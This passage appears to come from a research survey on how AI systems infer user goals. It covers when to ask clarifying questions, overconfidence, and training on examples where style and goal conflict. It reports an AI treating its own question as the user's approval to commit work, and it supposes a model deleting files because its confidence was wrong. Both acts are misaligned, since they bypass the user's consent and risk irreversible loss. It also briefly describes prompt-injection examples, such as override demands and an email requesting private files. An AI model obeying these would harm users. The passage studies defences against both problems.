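When nobody has stated the goal, the model can ask. Questions cost the user time, so a model should ask only when a mistake would cost more. If $p$ is the probability that its best guess is right, $L$ is the cost of acting on a wrong guess and $c$ is the cost of a question that would settle the matter, it should ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose a model is 95% sure that "clean up my desktop" means deleting the files. If it deletes them and is wrong, the user loses five hours of work. Answering a question would take the user half a minute. The expected loss from deleting the files is 5% of 300 minutes, or 15 minutes, so the model should ask. If it were 95% sure the user wanted the files sorted into folders, which would take two minutes to undo, the expected loss would be six seconds, so it should go ahead.

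This method can fail when the model's estimate of $p$ is wrong. A model that wrongly puts its confidence at 99.9% will delete the files without asking, because the expected loss is then only 18 seconds. Clarifying questions therefore help when the model is unsure of its reading, but not when it is confident in a wrong one. After receiving feedback in Ranjan and colleagues' memory test, Llama 3.3 was usually more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. For actions that are hard to undo, a fixed rule to ask first is safer than relying on the model's confidence, though it will produce some unnecessary questions.

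A model that asks the user a question also has to wait for the answer and use it. Claude once asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval. Software can prevent this by pausing after a question and accepting an answer only from the software's own record of what the user typed. It may be harder to ensure that the model uses the answer, since GPT-5.4 often failed to adjust its interpretation in tests by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues. Still, a direct answer should be easier to use than a hint.

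#### Training on cases where style and goal conflict

Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks to the training data, but they haven't tested this. The reasoning is easiest to see if we sort examples by wording and goal:

| | Harmful goal | Harmless goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording typical of attacks | A demand to override the rules and reveal private data | "What does the override button on my thermostat do?" |
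| Ordinary wording | A polite request in a stranger's email to forward private files | "Please summarise this email" |

If the training data contains only the top-left and bottom-right kinds of example, a model can succeed by learning the wording. Adding examples of the other two kinds makes that shortcut fail. But someone has to write them, and Li and colleagues note that it's unclear how they would affect the balance between stopping attacks and accepting harmless requests.

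Similar training has had somewhat encouraging results. Training on swapped examples made Wang and colleagues' model much more resistant to attacks, but the model then relied on position instead.

The same idea could apply to goals unrelated to attacks. Kwon's warm and neutral messages, each with a wish for praise or criticism, could serve as training examples in which tone doesn't predict the wish. This might work better than steering the model towards one response, which also suppressed feedback that people had asked for. To test this, researchers could train a model on these messages and then check whether it handles a different conflict between tone and goal, such as a calm request for urgent help.
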